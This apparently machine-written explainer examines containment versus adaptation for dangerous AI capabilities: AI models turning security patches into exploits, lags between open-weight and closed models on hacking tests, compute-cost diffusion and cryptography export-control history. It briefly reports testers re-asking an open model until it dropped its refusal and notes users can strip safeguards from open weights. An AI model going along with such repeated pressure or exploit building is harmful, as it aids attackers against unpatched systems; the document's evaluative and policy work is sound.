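# Containing dangerous capabilities or adapting to them when they will eventually spread

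## Containment, adaptation and the time before a capability spreads

New technologies sometimes give a few actors a dangerous ability that many others acquire later, such as making a pathogen or using an artificial intelligence (AI) model to find and attack weaknesses in software. Governments and companies can try to restrict who obtains the ability, which is called *containment* or, by many writers, nonproliferation. They can also use the time before it spreads to make the rest of society less vulnerable, which is called *adaptation*. Most policies combine the two. Advocates of each disagree about how long restriction delays the spread and whether anyone uses that time well.

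### One capability, two responses

A software patch (a fix for a flaw) protects the machines that install it, but attackers can also study it to find the flaw, which makes machines without the patch easier targets. Security specialists call the time between a patch's release and its installation on the affected machines the *patch gap*. For years defenders could tolerate this gap because turning a patch into a working attack (an exploit) took scarce experts weeks.

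In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic tested how far AI has changed this. They gave Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time, 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser. The model built working exploits for eight of them, the first in just under an hour. These fixes reached users in a release a median of 19 days after they appeared in Firefox's public source code. On 21 patches for the core of Microsoft Windows, the model produced eight complete exploits, at about $2,000 each. The Firefox tests ran against one component of the browser on its own, and a real attack also has to find victims and avoid detection, so these figures describe only one step of an attack, though it used to be the slowest.

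Containment would keep the model away from attackers. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which limited the model to a few major technology companies, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Such *staged access* gives a capability to vetted users, usually defenders, before or instead of the public. The US government then barred access to the model worldwide, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Officials lifted the restriction at the end of June.

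Software maintainers also practice containment on a smaller scale, by keeping a newly found flaw secret until its patch is ready. Keeping flaws secret has become harder. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a developer who knew only roughly what a flaw concerned, but whose AI agents found it well before the public patch.

Adaptation would leave the model alone and strengthen the defenses against it. Mozilla now releases small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Xiao and colleagues would rewrite critical components in programming languages that rule out whole classes of flaws. An organization that cannot patch quickly can still divide its network so that a break-in stays local, and keep offline backups to rebuild from.

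Adaptation takes time, and organizations are already slow to fix known flaws. According to Verizon's 2026 figures, cited by the security news site The Hacker News (2026), organizations took a median of 43 days to fix a flaw that attackers were known to exploit, up from 32 a year earlier, and fully patched only 26 percent of such flaws. Meanwhile, attackers are equipping themselves. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that in November 2026 Google found an AI framework built to analyze security patches and generate exploits.

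### Containment and its limits

*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from its first holders to many other actors. AI capabilities spread most widely through *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall the copies, and a user with modest skill can remove the safeguards.

Containment covers any measure that limits who obtains a capability, such as secrecy, export controls, licensing or withheld release. Its vocabulary in AI policy comes from weapons control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the approach most fully. Its aim is to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. The paper proposes that states treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium, by tracking them and stopping smuggling. The chips are a *choke point*, a scarce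 input that a capability requires and that someone can monitor or withhold. The paper also proposes that developers guard the weights of their strongest models against theft and that AI services detect and block malicious use.

Containment limits who receives a capability, and it can be brief. Hendrycks and colleagues would let sellers ship chips to licensed buyers. Project Glasswing gave the restricted model to the companies best placed to use it for repairs. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, an April 2025 essay responding to Hendrycks and colleagues, Helen Toner rejects the goal of restricting dangerous AI indefinitely. But she welcomes the existing lag of months or years between the best private models and their open equivalents, and would lengthen it slightly.

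Delay is also different from prevention, and a simple model makes the difference exact. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, considers a laboratory that withholds an AI model while other actors look for a substitute: they develop one, steal one, or wait for a competitor's release. If an actor finds substitutes at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance that it has one after t years is

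1 − e^(−λt).

For any λ above zero, this probability approaches certainty over time, so withholding can only delay such an actor. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, which gives a 61 percent chance of a substitute within one year and 94 percent within three. For ordinary defenders, who have less money and fewer contacts, it sets λ at 0.70, which gives a 50 percent chance within one year. These rates are assumptions that no one has measured, but they illustrate how a restriction can delay some groups longer than others. It might delay a hospital's security staff longer than it delays a foreign intelligence agency. It would delay amateur attackers longest, since they have almost no way to get a substitute themselves.

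In the same model, staged access gives vetted defenders an exclusive head start only if they finish deploying their protection before the general release and before attackers find a substitute.

### Adaptation and resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) brought the word "adaptation" into this debate from climate policy, where it refers to measures such as building flood defenses, as distinct from cutting emissions. The paper defines it as reducing the expected harm from AI by adjusting other aspects of society, while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. A measure therefore counts as adaptation if it would help even if attackers already had the tool.

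Cars are a familiar example of adaptation. Bernardi's essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drunk driving caused much of the decline, and it didn't require limiting who could own a car.

Adaptation includes AI that finds and repairs flaws, but also stockpiles of protective equipment, vaccine factories that can scale up quickly, training for the people who run power grids, and plans for restoring services after an attack. People often understand it more narrowly, as "using good AI to defeat bad AI", a phrase Toner coined to criticize that view. The narrow view also makes adaptation depend entirely on the *offense-defense balance*, meaning whether a capability held by both sides helps attackers or defenders more, whereas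 a stockpile of masks is useful in either case.

Some measures count as either containment or adaptation, depending on which capability one has in mind. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the orders for dangerous sequences, and Toner lists such screening among the adaptive measures. That is right if the concern is AI that gives biological advice, because the advice has spread and screening makes it less useful. If the concern is the ability to build a pathogen, the same screening is containment at a choke point. Much of the argument between the two camps goes away once they name the capability they mean.

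*Resilience* is a society's ability to adapt to harm, withstand it and recover from it. An adaptation is a particular change, such as a faster patching schedule, and resilience lets a society keep making such changes. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" only for the capacity to adapt, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also includes the ability to resist, absorb and recover from shocks.

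Resilience also affects how dangerous a release is. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the same model can fall above or below the threshold of acceptable risk, depending on which society receives it and when. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, made societal resilience a fourth pillar of safety research because growing misuse showed that prevention alone was insufficient. However, the *International AI Safety Report* finds little evidence that particular resilience measures work against AI-enabled harm.

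### The buffer

Toner's own contribution is the *adaptation buffer*, the time between learning that a dangerous capability is coming and its becoming widely available. Limited containment lengthens the buffer by delaying wide availability, and better forecasting lengthens it by giving earlier warning. In April 2025, Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

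Whether a buffer is long enough depends on the *adaptation time*, which is how long the necessary defenses take to build and put in place. If B is the buffer, A the adaptation time and s the time people waste before they start, then the *exposure period*, when the capability is widespread and the defenses are not yet in place, lasts

s + A − B,

or zero if that number is negative. Suppose a capability will be everywhere in 12 months, the defenses need 18, and work starts three months late. Society is then exposed for nine months. Containment that adds nine months to B closes the exposure, and so does any mixture of extra delay, earlier starts and faster building that adds up to nine. Containment that adds two years while nobody builds anything only moves the exposure to a later date.

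Exposure already occurs in software, at the scale of single flaws. At the end of August 2026, one operator working with a cheap open-weight model used two flaws disclosed four days earlier to break into 395 organizations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The count comes from the security firm GreyNoise, which Ezra and Zhang (2026) cite in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, a newsletter of the investment firm a16z.

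A buffer can also vanish without warning. Toner concedes that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in public hands much better at hacking. B would then be close to zero, and a society could rely only on the resilience it already had.

### Fixed-capability and frontier targets

Policies to contain AI can have a *fixed-capability target*, which is one level of ability, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen or hack a power grid, or a *frontier target*, which is whatever is most advanced at the time. Toner's case against indefinite nonproliferation depends on this distinction, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance falls steeply once someone has reached it.

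To show the consequence, she imagines a world in which advances in nuclear technology kept reducing the amount of uranium, and the degree of enrichment, needed for a small bomb. At first inspectors could manage by watching only large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. As the requirements fell, they would have to watch more people and more material, until anyone with a big enough plot of land came under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective. Real nuclear technology has not developed like this, which helps explain why controls on uranium have remained workable.

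The thought experiment shows where the comparison between chips and uranium is weak. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that chips are physical, that few companies can make them, and that more computing power yields more capable models. These facts support controls aimed at the frontier, and Toner agrees. She thinks export controls can realistically reduce the number of actors who can assemble hundreds of thousands of leading chips. But they are useless for stopping someone from putting eight in a basement, and that few will eventually be enough for a given capability. Bernardi and colleagues had noted the same difficulty a year earlier. They argued that restrictions on an absolute level of capability would have to cover ever smaller actors, perhaps one day individual citizens, while restrictions on relative capability might stay feasible.

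Much of this depends on whether the cost of a given capability keeps falling. If it stopped falling, the uranium analogy would hold and a fixed-capability target could last for decades. While it falls, the two targets coincide only when a capability is new. For example, restricting Mythos Preview in April 2026 restricted both the most advanced hacking model and the ability to build exploits from patches in an afternoon. As other developers catch up, restricting the newest model no longer contains the older ability. Toner limits her argument to misuse by malicious people and does not extend it to rivalry between states over the most advanced systems or to the danger that people lose control of AI.

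### Three questions and three older records

For any dangerous capability, a policymaker needs to know how long it will take to spread, what must happen before then, and when containment is worthwhile. There are only a few years of experience with these questions in AI, so evidence must also come from older cases. Export controls on cryptography, efforts against biological weapons and the handling of software flaws are useful to consider together because each involved restricting something different.

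Cryptography spread as knowledge, in the form of mathematical methods and computer code that anyone can copy easily. Biological weapons also require materials and practical skill, and governments can license and track the materials. The Australia Group, an informal consortium of countries, coordinates export controls on them. In software, the dangerous knowledge is of a flaw in a particular product, which the product's owner can repair. Knowing about the flaw is no longer useful to attackers once everyone has installed the repair.

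That last feature is unusual, and it limits how far lessons from the 2026 experience with hacking models apply to other dangers. A commentary in Just Security, an online forum on security and law, argues that restricted access suits cyber risks especially well, because AI that discovers flaws can help repair them at scale almost as readily as it helps attackers. Other kinds of risk may call for a different response. AI shares features with all three cases. A model's weights can be copied as easily as a published cipher, the chips that train it are goods that customs officers can count, and much of the damage a hacking model can do depends on flaws that somebody can fix.

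## Why capabilities spread, and how long the gap lasts for AI

AI capabilities often spread because someone publishes or steals a model. They would spread even if nobody did, because training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a simple model of this process to explain why the developers with the most money tend to find dangerous capabilities first, and to give a rough way to calculate how long everyone else takes to follow.

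### The access effect and the performance effect

A developer spends i dollars on *compute*, the computing operations that train a model. Chip prices determine how many operations b the money buys, so b = f_h(i). The quality of the algorithms determines how well a model trained with b operations performs, so p = f_a(b). Combining the two gives

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so reaching a fixed level of performance takes less money each year, and more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. A fixed amount of money also buys more performance each year, which they call the *performance effect*.

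Performance here means something measurable, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word of a text. A capability is something the model can do, such as write a working exploit, and it may appear rather suddenly once performance passes some threshold. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, none of whom can at first train a model with some dangerous capability X. As efficiency improves, the large developer becomes able to afford such a model, then the company, and eventually the individual, although neither the company nor the individual has raised its spending. By then, because of the performance effect, the large developer's models have advanced well past X, perhaps to another dangerous capability that nobody else has.

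The first developer to reach a dangerous capability can warn society only if it looks for the capability and reports it. Developers can miss what their own models can do until the public has them. Some dangerous capabilities may also come from small, specialized models that many actors could afford from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in the same year.

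The leader's advantage shrinks wherever extra performance stops being useful. This makes misuse harder to control, since an attacker only needs a model good enough for the attack.

### A worked example

Suppose a leading developer spends $100 million to train the first model with a dangerous capability, and a smaller actor has $1 million. The smaller actor must wait until the cost has fallen a hundredfold. If it falls by a factor of r each year, the wait in years is

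log(100) / log(r).

The wait is about 4.2 years if the cost falls threefold a year, and 2 years if it falls tenfold. By the end of those 2 years, the leader can buy for $100 million what would have cost $10 billion at the start.

Now suppose the leader had been willing to spend $1 billion. With costs falling tenfold a year, the gap grows to three years, but only because the leader discovers the capability a year earlier. The smaller actor still gets it on the same date. So a spending race among leaders gives everyone else more warning if the leaders disclose what they find, but it doesn't slow the spread.

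The result depends heavily on r, which nobody knows well. The most common estimate used to be about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates close to that, including a guess of fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Newer estimates are higher, partly because they include the later stages of training, when developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text.

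*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written by a researcher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls. It sorts models from 2023 to 2025 by ability and, for each level, fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines falls about 60-fold. The forecast for the following year is more cautious, at about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

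*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The essay acknowledges that the data are weak. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) become too easy too quickly to track progress over many years. Some developers also tune their models to the benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

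| Yearly fall in cost | Wait for an actor with $1 million | Wait for an actor with $10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 50-fold | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |

These waits need adjusting in both directions. The estimates of r count operations, so they leave out the falling price of chips. If the number of operations per dollar doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues found for earlier AI chips, the 4.2-year wait drops to about 3.2 years and the 2-year wait to about 1.7. Other factors lengthen the waits. The formula assumes that every actor benefits equally from better methods, but leading developers increasingly keep theirs secret, and some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an experiment that Epoch AI discusses, the Transformer,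 the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. An actor with a small budget would gain less from such an improvement than the table assumes.

One pair of models suggests that a wealthy follower can close most of the gap much sooner than the older threefold figure implies. In data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on a general index of ability. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released under six months later, scores 148. The estimated training compute is 6.6 × 10^25 operations for GPT-5 and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, about 11 times less. This is weak evidence, since it is only one pair and the GPT-5 compute estimate is labeled speculative.

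### Ways around the cost of training

The table assumes that the smaller actor trains its own model from scratch, but most would not. They could instead train on another model's outputs, steal a model, or wait for someone to release one.

Training on the outputs of a stronger model is called *distillation*. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. If an actor could save as much on the $100 million model, it would cost $3 million. Someone with $1 million would then wait one year if the cost fell threefold a year, or about six months if it fell tenfold. DistilBERT was a small copy of a small model, so the saving may not carry over to the hardest abilities. Distillation probably also accounts for some of the yearly fall in training compute, so this calculation counts part of the saving twice.

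Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training and needs only the computers to run it. Pilz and colleagues expect competitors, states and major terrorist groups to attempt such theft. A public release of the weights removes the training cost for everyone at once. From then on, the cost that matters is the price of using the model. Headlines about AI getting cheaper often refer to this price, which does not belong in the formula above.

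Commey combines these routes by giving each a yearly rate and adding the rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an actor would need four years on average to train its own model (a rate of 0.25), ten years to steal one (0.1) and one year to receive one from a competitor's release (1.0). The total rate is 1.35, so the average wait is 1/1.35 years, or about nine months. Preventing all theft would lengthen the wait by less than a month, while stopping the competitor's release would lengthen it to almost three years. Adding the rates assumes that the routes are independent, which is doubtful, since a new training method could help several developers at once. Still, it seems right to rely on the general point that the wait depends mostly on the fastest route, so closing a slow one adds little time.

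Most people get an AI capability soonest when a company with a large budget releases open weights. This is why the gaps that researchers measure last for months rather than the years shown in the table.

### The measured gap between open and closed models

Researchers usually measure the gap by taking an open-weight model, finding the earliest closed model that performed as well, and counting the time between them. People can use closed models only through the developer's service.

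The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap for hacking in detail in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. The easiest tasks need some technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest need an expert with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, four months earlier, and this held at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was five months behind. Only eight of the 70 tasks are at the expert level, so the evidence is weakest for the most worrying abilities.

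AISI also ran the models in simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has few such networks. When a model stalls, it's also unclear whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of what it was doing over a long task.

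Together these tests give the published range of four to seven months. AISI had earlier found a gap of six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The newer range probably overstates the gap slightly, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

The open models were also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with the comparable Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices affect how many attempts an attacker can afford, but they don't measure what the models cost to train.

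The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 at about the same time and got a similar answer with different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber ability level with Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier, and its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, from six months earlier. To compare models that took different tests, CAISI borrowed a method from human exams. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model answers correctly is

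1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question gets it right half the time. CAISI fitted abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks for its overall comparison, and fitted the cyber comparison separately. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a similar framework that puts both on one scale.

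By October 2026 the best open model for hacking was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared it with closed models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, put the gap at about five months, counting from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview to the arrival of an open model with similarly strong abilities.

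The gap in general ability looks shorter than the gap in hacking. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, the general gap averaged about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, the gap was about seven months. The hacking gap has narrowed in AISI's figures, but the general gap has hardly changed, so there isn't a clear trend across all abilities.

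The size of the gap also depends on the day it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. No better open model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows until the next strong open release, averages over time are longer than release-day figures.

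There is much less evidence about the gap in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a comparison that OpenAI made before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. However, the best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the test may have been too easy to show a gap. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than US models did, but it was testing safeguards and did not check whether the answers were correct.

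### What the measurements leave out

Two models with equal benchmark scores may not be equally useful. In one software test, CAISI has models rewrite programs in a different programming language. It keeps the test private so that developers cannot train on the questions. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent, compared with 75 and 81 percent on a well-known public test of software repair. The private test may simply be harder, but GLM-5.2 also scored clearly below Claude Opus 4.6 on it, although Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 higher at coding. Epoch AI's staff also tried six models on tasks from their own work, and Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

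Measuring the lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. On a test of building exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available points, while GPT-5.5, released less than two months earlier, earned 41 percent. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, and it cautioned in its July report that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

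AISI's simulated networks contain no defenders who respond to an intrusion, so the results may overstate what all the models can do. But the comparison can also understate the danger of open models, which can be more useful to an attacker than closed models with the same score. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use and ban users. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, occasionally refused a task, AISI repeated the request a few times until it complied.

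Measured lags also describe the past, while a policymaker wants to know when today's best ability will reach everyone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on international agreements to restrain AI, separates two quantities that people often confuse. The *calendar lag* is the time since the leader had the follower's present ability. The *catch-up time* is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. In the paper's model, a follower does its own research and also learns from the leader, closing a fixed fraction of the gap each month. The two quantities can therefore differ. A follower that is six months behind might catch up in three, or might need a year if the leader's last advance was unusually hard to copy. A six-month lag today is evidence of how long defenders have, but it doesn't guarantee them six months.

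### When a buffer starts and ends

Published lags usually start at the closed model's public release, because outsiders can see that date. The developer has the model earlier, sometimes much earlier. Epoch AI lists two dates for OpenAI's o3: December 20, 2024, when the company presented it, and April 16, 2025, when customers could use it. Counting from the earlier date adds nearly four months, which is as long as the average gap in 2026. OpenAI's researchers must have seen what the model could do even before the December presentation.

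The adaptation buffer can start earlier still, because it begins when people learn that a capability is coming. Suppose good evidence appears in July that AI will soon be able to do something dangerous. A developer finds the ability in a private model the following January and releases the model in April. An open-weight equivalent appears in September. The gap is five months if counted from the release, as is usual, and eight if counted from the developer's discovery. The adaptation buffer, which began in July, is 14 months.

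The extra months help defenders, such as a hospital's security staff, only if the company that discovers a dangerous capability shares what it found. Pilz and colleagues call the time between a leading developer's discovery of a capability and its spread to malicious actors the *critical period*. They want governments to make leading developers test for dangerous capabilities and share the results. Toner's buffer is longer but less certain, because it starts from a forecast that may be wrong.

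The buffer also ends at different times for different attackers. Commey separates the day someone obtains a model from the day they can use it effectively. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so a well-funded criminal group could use one before an amateur with a home computer could. That further delay may be short. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the best models of a year earlier, or even more recent ones. An amateur who can rent a server doesn't have to wait for the smaller model. Defenses against the best-equipped attackers therefore have to be ready first.

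### Two ways to lengthen it

When Toner presses people who talk about nonproliferation, many turn out to want only a limited delay. They would hold back open releases of new capabilities for a year or two and make it harder for China to steal American models. A year is long compared with the measured gaps, and it would at least double the time defenders get to prepare for hacking tools.

Such a delay works only if it covers the developers who would otherwise release first. According to Raschka's figures, in early December 2026 the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the leading closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The overall gap would not have changed if only American companies had withheld their weights, and it would have been about three months longer if only Chinese companies had. A longer delay would have required companies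 in both countries to withhold theirs.

Better forecasting lengthens the buffer by starting it earlier. Toner gives the example of trials in which AI companies measure how much a model improves people's ability to do something dangerous, such as work toward a biological weapon. A series of such trials can reveal that a capability is close before any model fully has it. Forecasting has fewer drawbacks than delay because it doesn't keep the technology from anyone, and foreign competitors can't undo it.

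Forecasting has its own weaknesses. Performance tends to improve smoothly, but capabilities can appear abruptly, so a trial that finds little danger this year may be weak evidence that the next model is safe. A warning also helps only if organizations start work earlier because of it.

Forecasting and delay also help with different kinds of preparation. A government that expects a capability next year can already stockpile protective equipment, train power grid operators and pay to replace older software. But it cannot use the new model to search its own systems for flaws until defenders get access to the model, so the time for that work runs from that day until an equivalent open model is released, however early the warning came.

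## Restricting knowledge: the export controls on cryptography

From the 1970s until 2000, the US government tried to slow the spread of strong encryption, which gives cryptography a far longer record of containment than AI. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government kept new methods secret, as its British allies did, and restricted exports of products that used them. Both measures protected governments' ability to read other people's messages but left many ordinary users with weaker protection than they could have had.

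### What the government feared

The National Security Agency (NSA) makes codes for the US government and intercepts foreign communications, a practice called signals intelligence. In the 1990s it got much of that intelligence by sifting large volumes of unencrypted traffic. If ordinary software encrypted everything, the agency would struggle even to pick out the messages worth trying to decrypt. Police similarly feared that encryption would hamper their wiretaps.

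*Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's article for the NSA's history center, quotes a 1979 warning from the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler. He expected better commercial devices to hamper analysts, and he thought the agency's technical lead would shrink as outsiders discovered ideas it believed only it knew.

*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council report, is the fullest account of the policy from its own time. It was written by a committee of 16 people, 13 of whom had security clearances. The committee concluded that the export controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption, and to give the government a detailed look at new products, and some influence over them, whenever a company applied to export one. Senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read foreign messages would decline in the long run, so it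 is fair to judge the controls by how long they delayed the spread of strong encryption and how much harm they did.

### How long secrecy held

Two discoveries that governments kept secret have well-documented dates, because people who took part later wrote about them.

In older cryptographic systems, the sender and the recipient had to share a secret key beforehand, and distributing keys was difficult for armed forces. James Ellis, who worked for Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, realized that they could avoid this if the recipient took part in the encryption, which is the idea behind public-key cryptography. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the question of whether such a system was possible came to him in bed one night, and that he proved it was possible in theory within a few minutes. He wrote up the proof in January 1970.

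Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical version in November 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends the sender only their product, N. The sender turns the message into a number M, raises it to the power N, and sends the remainder after dividing by N:

C = M^N mod N.

Recovering M from C is easy for someone who knows P and Q. An eavesdropper sees only N and C, and nobody knew a fast way to factor a large N. This method is a special case of RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found independently and described in April 1977.

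Two months after Cocks, a third GCHQ employee, Malcolm Williamson, described another scheme in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). He later found a simpler one, almost identical to the one Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in November 1976. GCHQ did not announce that it had been first until December 1997. Diffie has accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to *Going to war over prime numbers* in Times Higher Education. GCHQ also posted scans of the 1970 and 1973 papers, which closely match the retyped copies it had released before.

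The other discovery is differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers. An IBM team knew it by 1974, when the team was designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the US standard for unclassified data in 1977. DES mixes its key into a message with an operation written ⊕, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose an attacker has two messages, a and b, encrypted under the same unknown key k. Then

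(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

The key cancels out, so the attacker can track how the difference between the two messages changes as they pass through the cipher. With enough pairs, the attacker can work out the key from the pattern of differences.

Coppersmith (1994), a member of the DES design team, reports in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM withheld the reasons for its design after discussions with the NSA. Publishing them would have revealed the attack now called differential cryptanalysis and lost the United States an advantage over other countries. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began working on the same attack in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, confirm that Coppersmith told them about the earlier discovery after they had published theirs.

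| Discovery | Known in secret | Published | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption without a shared secret key | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years, 5 months |
| Encryption with large primes (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years, 4 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years |

These intervals differ by a factor of almost five. Demand probably explains part of the difference. Growing computer networks needed a way to share keys between strangers, so several academics were looking for one, while far fewer people outside government were trying to break ciphers. The list leaves out secrets that nobody has rediscovered, so the typical secret may last longer than these did. Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known, and he refused to answer.

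Insiders underestimated how close outsiders were to matching their work. In July 1976, after Diffie and Hellman had presented the general idea of public-key cryptography, Ellis wrote in a classified paper that the two had little idea how to make it work. Bomgardner reports that they had found a way a month later. By October, an NSA official had filed a memorandum with the subject "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret".

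IBM used its secret knowledge of differential attacks to protect the public. It designed DES so that such an attack would require the target's own machine to encrypt about 2^47 messages chosen by the attacker, which was impractical. Designers who didn't know the secret couldn't protect their ciphers this way. After a researcher broke the first version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, NTT doubled the number of scrambling rounds from four to eight. Biham and Shamir's differential attack worked on that version too, and on later ones with up to 31 rounds. Secrecy also reduced trust in DES, because many people suspected that IBM was hiding a deliberate weakness.

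### Licenses, key lengths and escrow

By the 1980s the basic methods were public, and the US government relied on controlling products. It classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed State Department approval to export it. The department could take as long as it liked, and courts could not review its decisions. The rules also covered technical information. In 1994 officials let a network engineer, Philip Karn, export a textbook with complete programs for several strong ciphers, but required a license for a diskette with the same programs.

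A product could escape these rules by moving to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses, where products needed only one government review, with deadlines. From 1992, mass-market software qualified if it used either of two approved ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. DES keys have 56 bits, so they are 2^16, or 65,536, times as hard to search. Public keys used to exchange these message keys could have up to 512 bits. They have to be longer because an attacker can break them by factoring, which is much faster than trying every possible key.

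The National Research Council's committee found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. The rules made an exception for banks, which could export strong encryption for financial transactions, and the government usually licensed American companies to use it in their own foreign offices. In effect this was staged access, in which the largest and most trusted users got strong encryption first.

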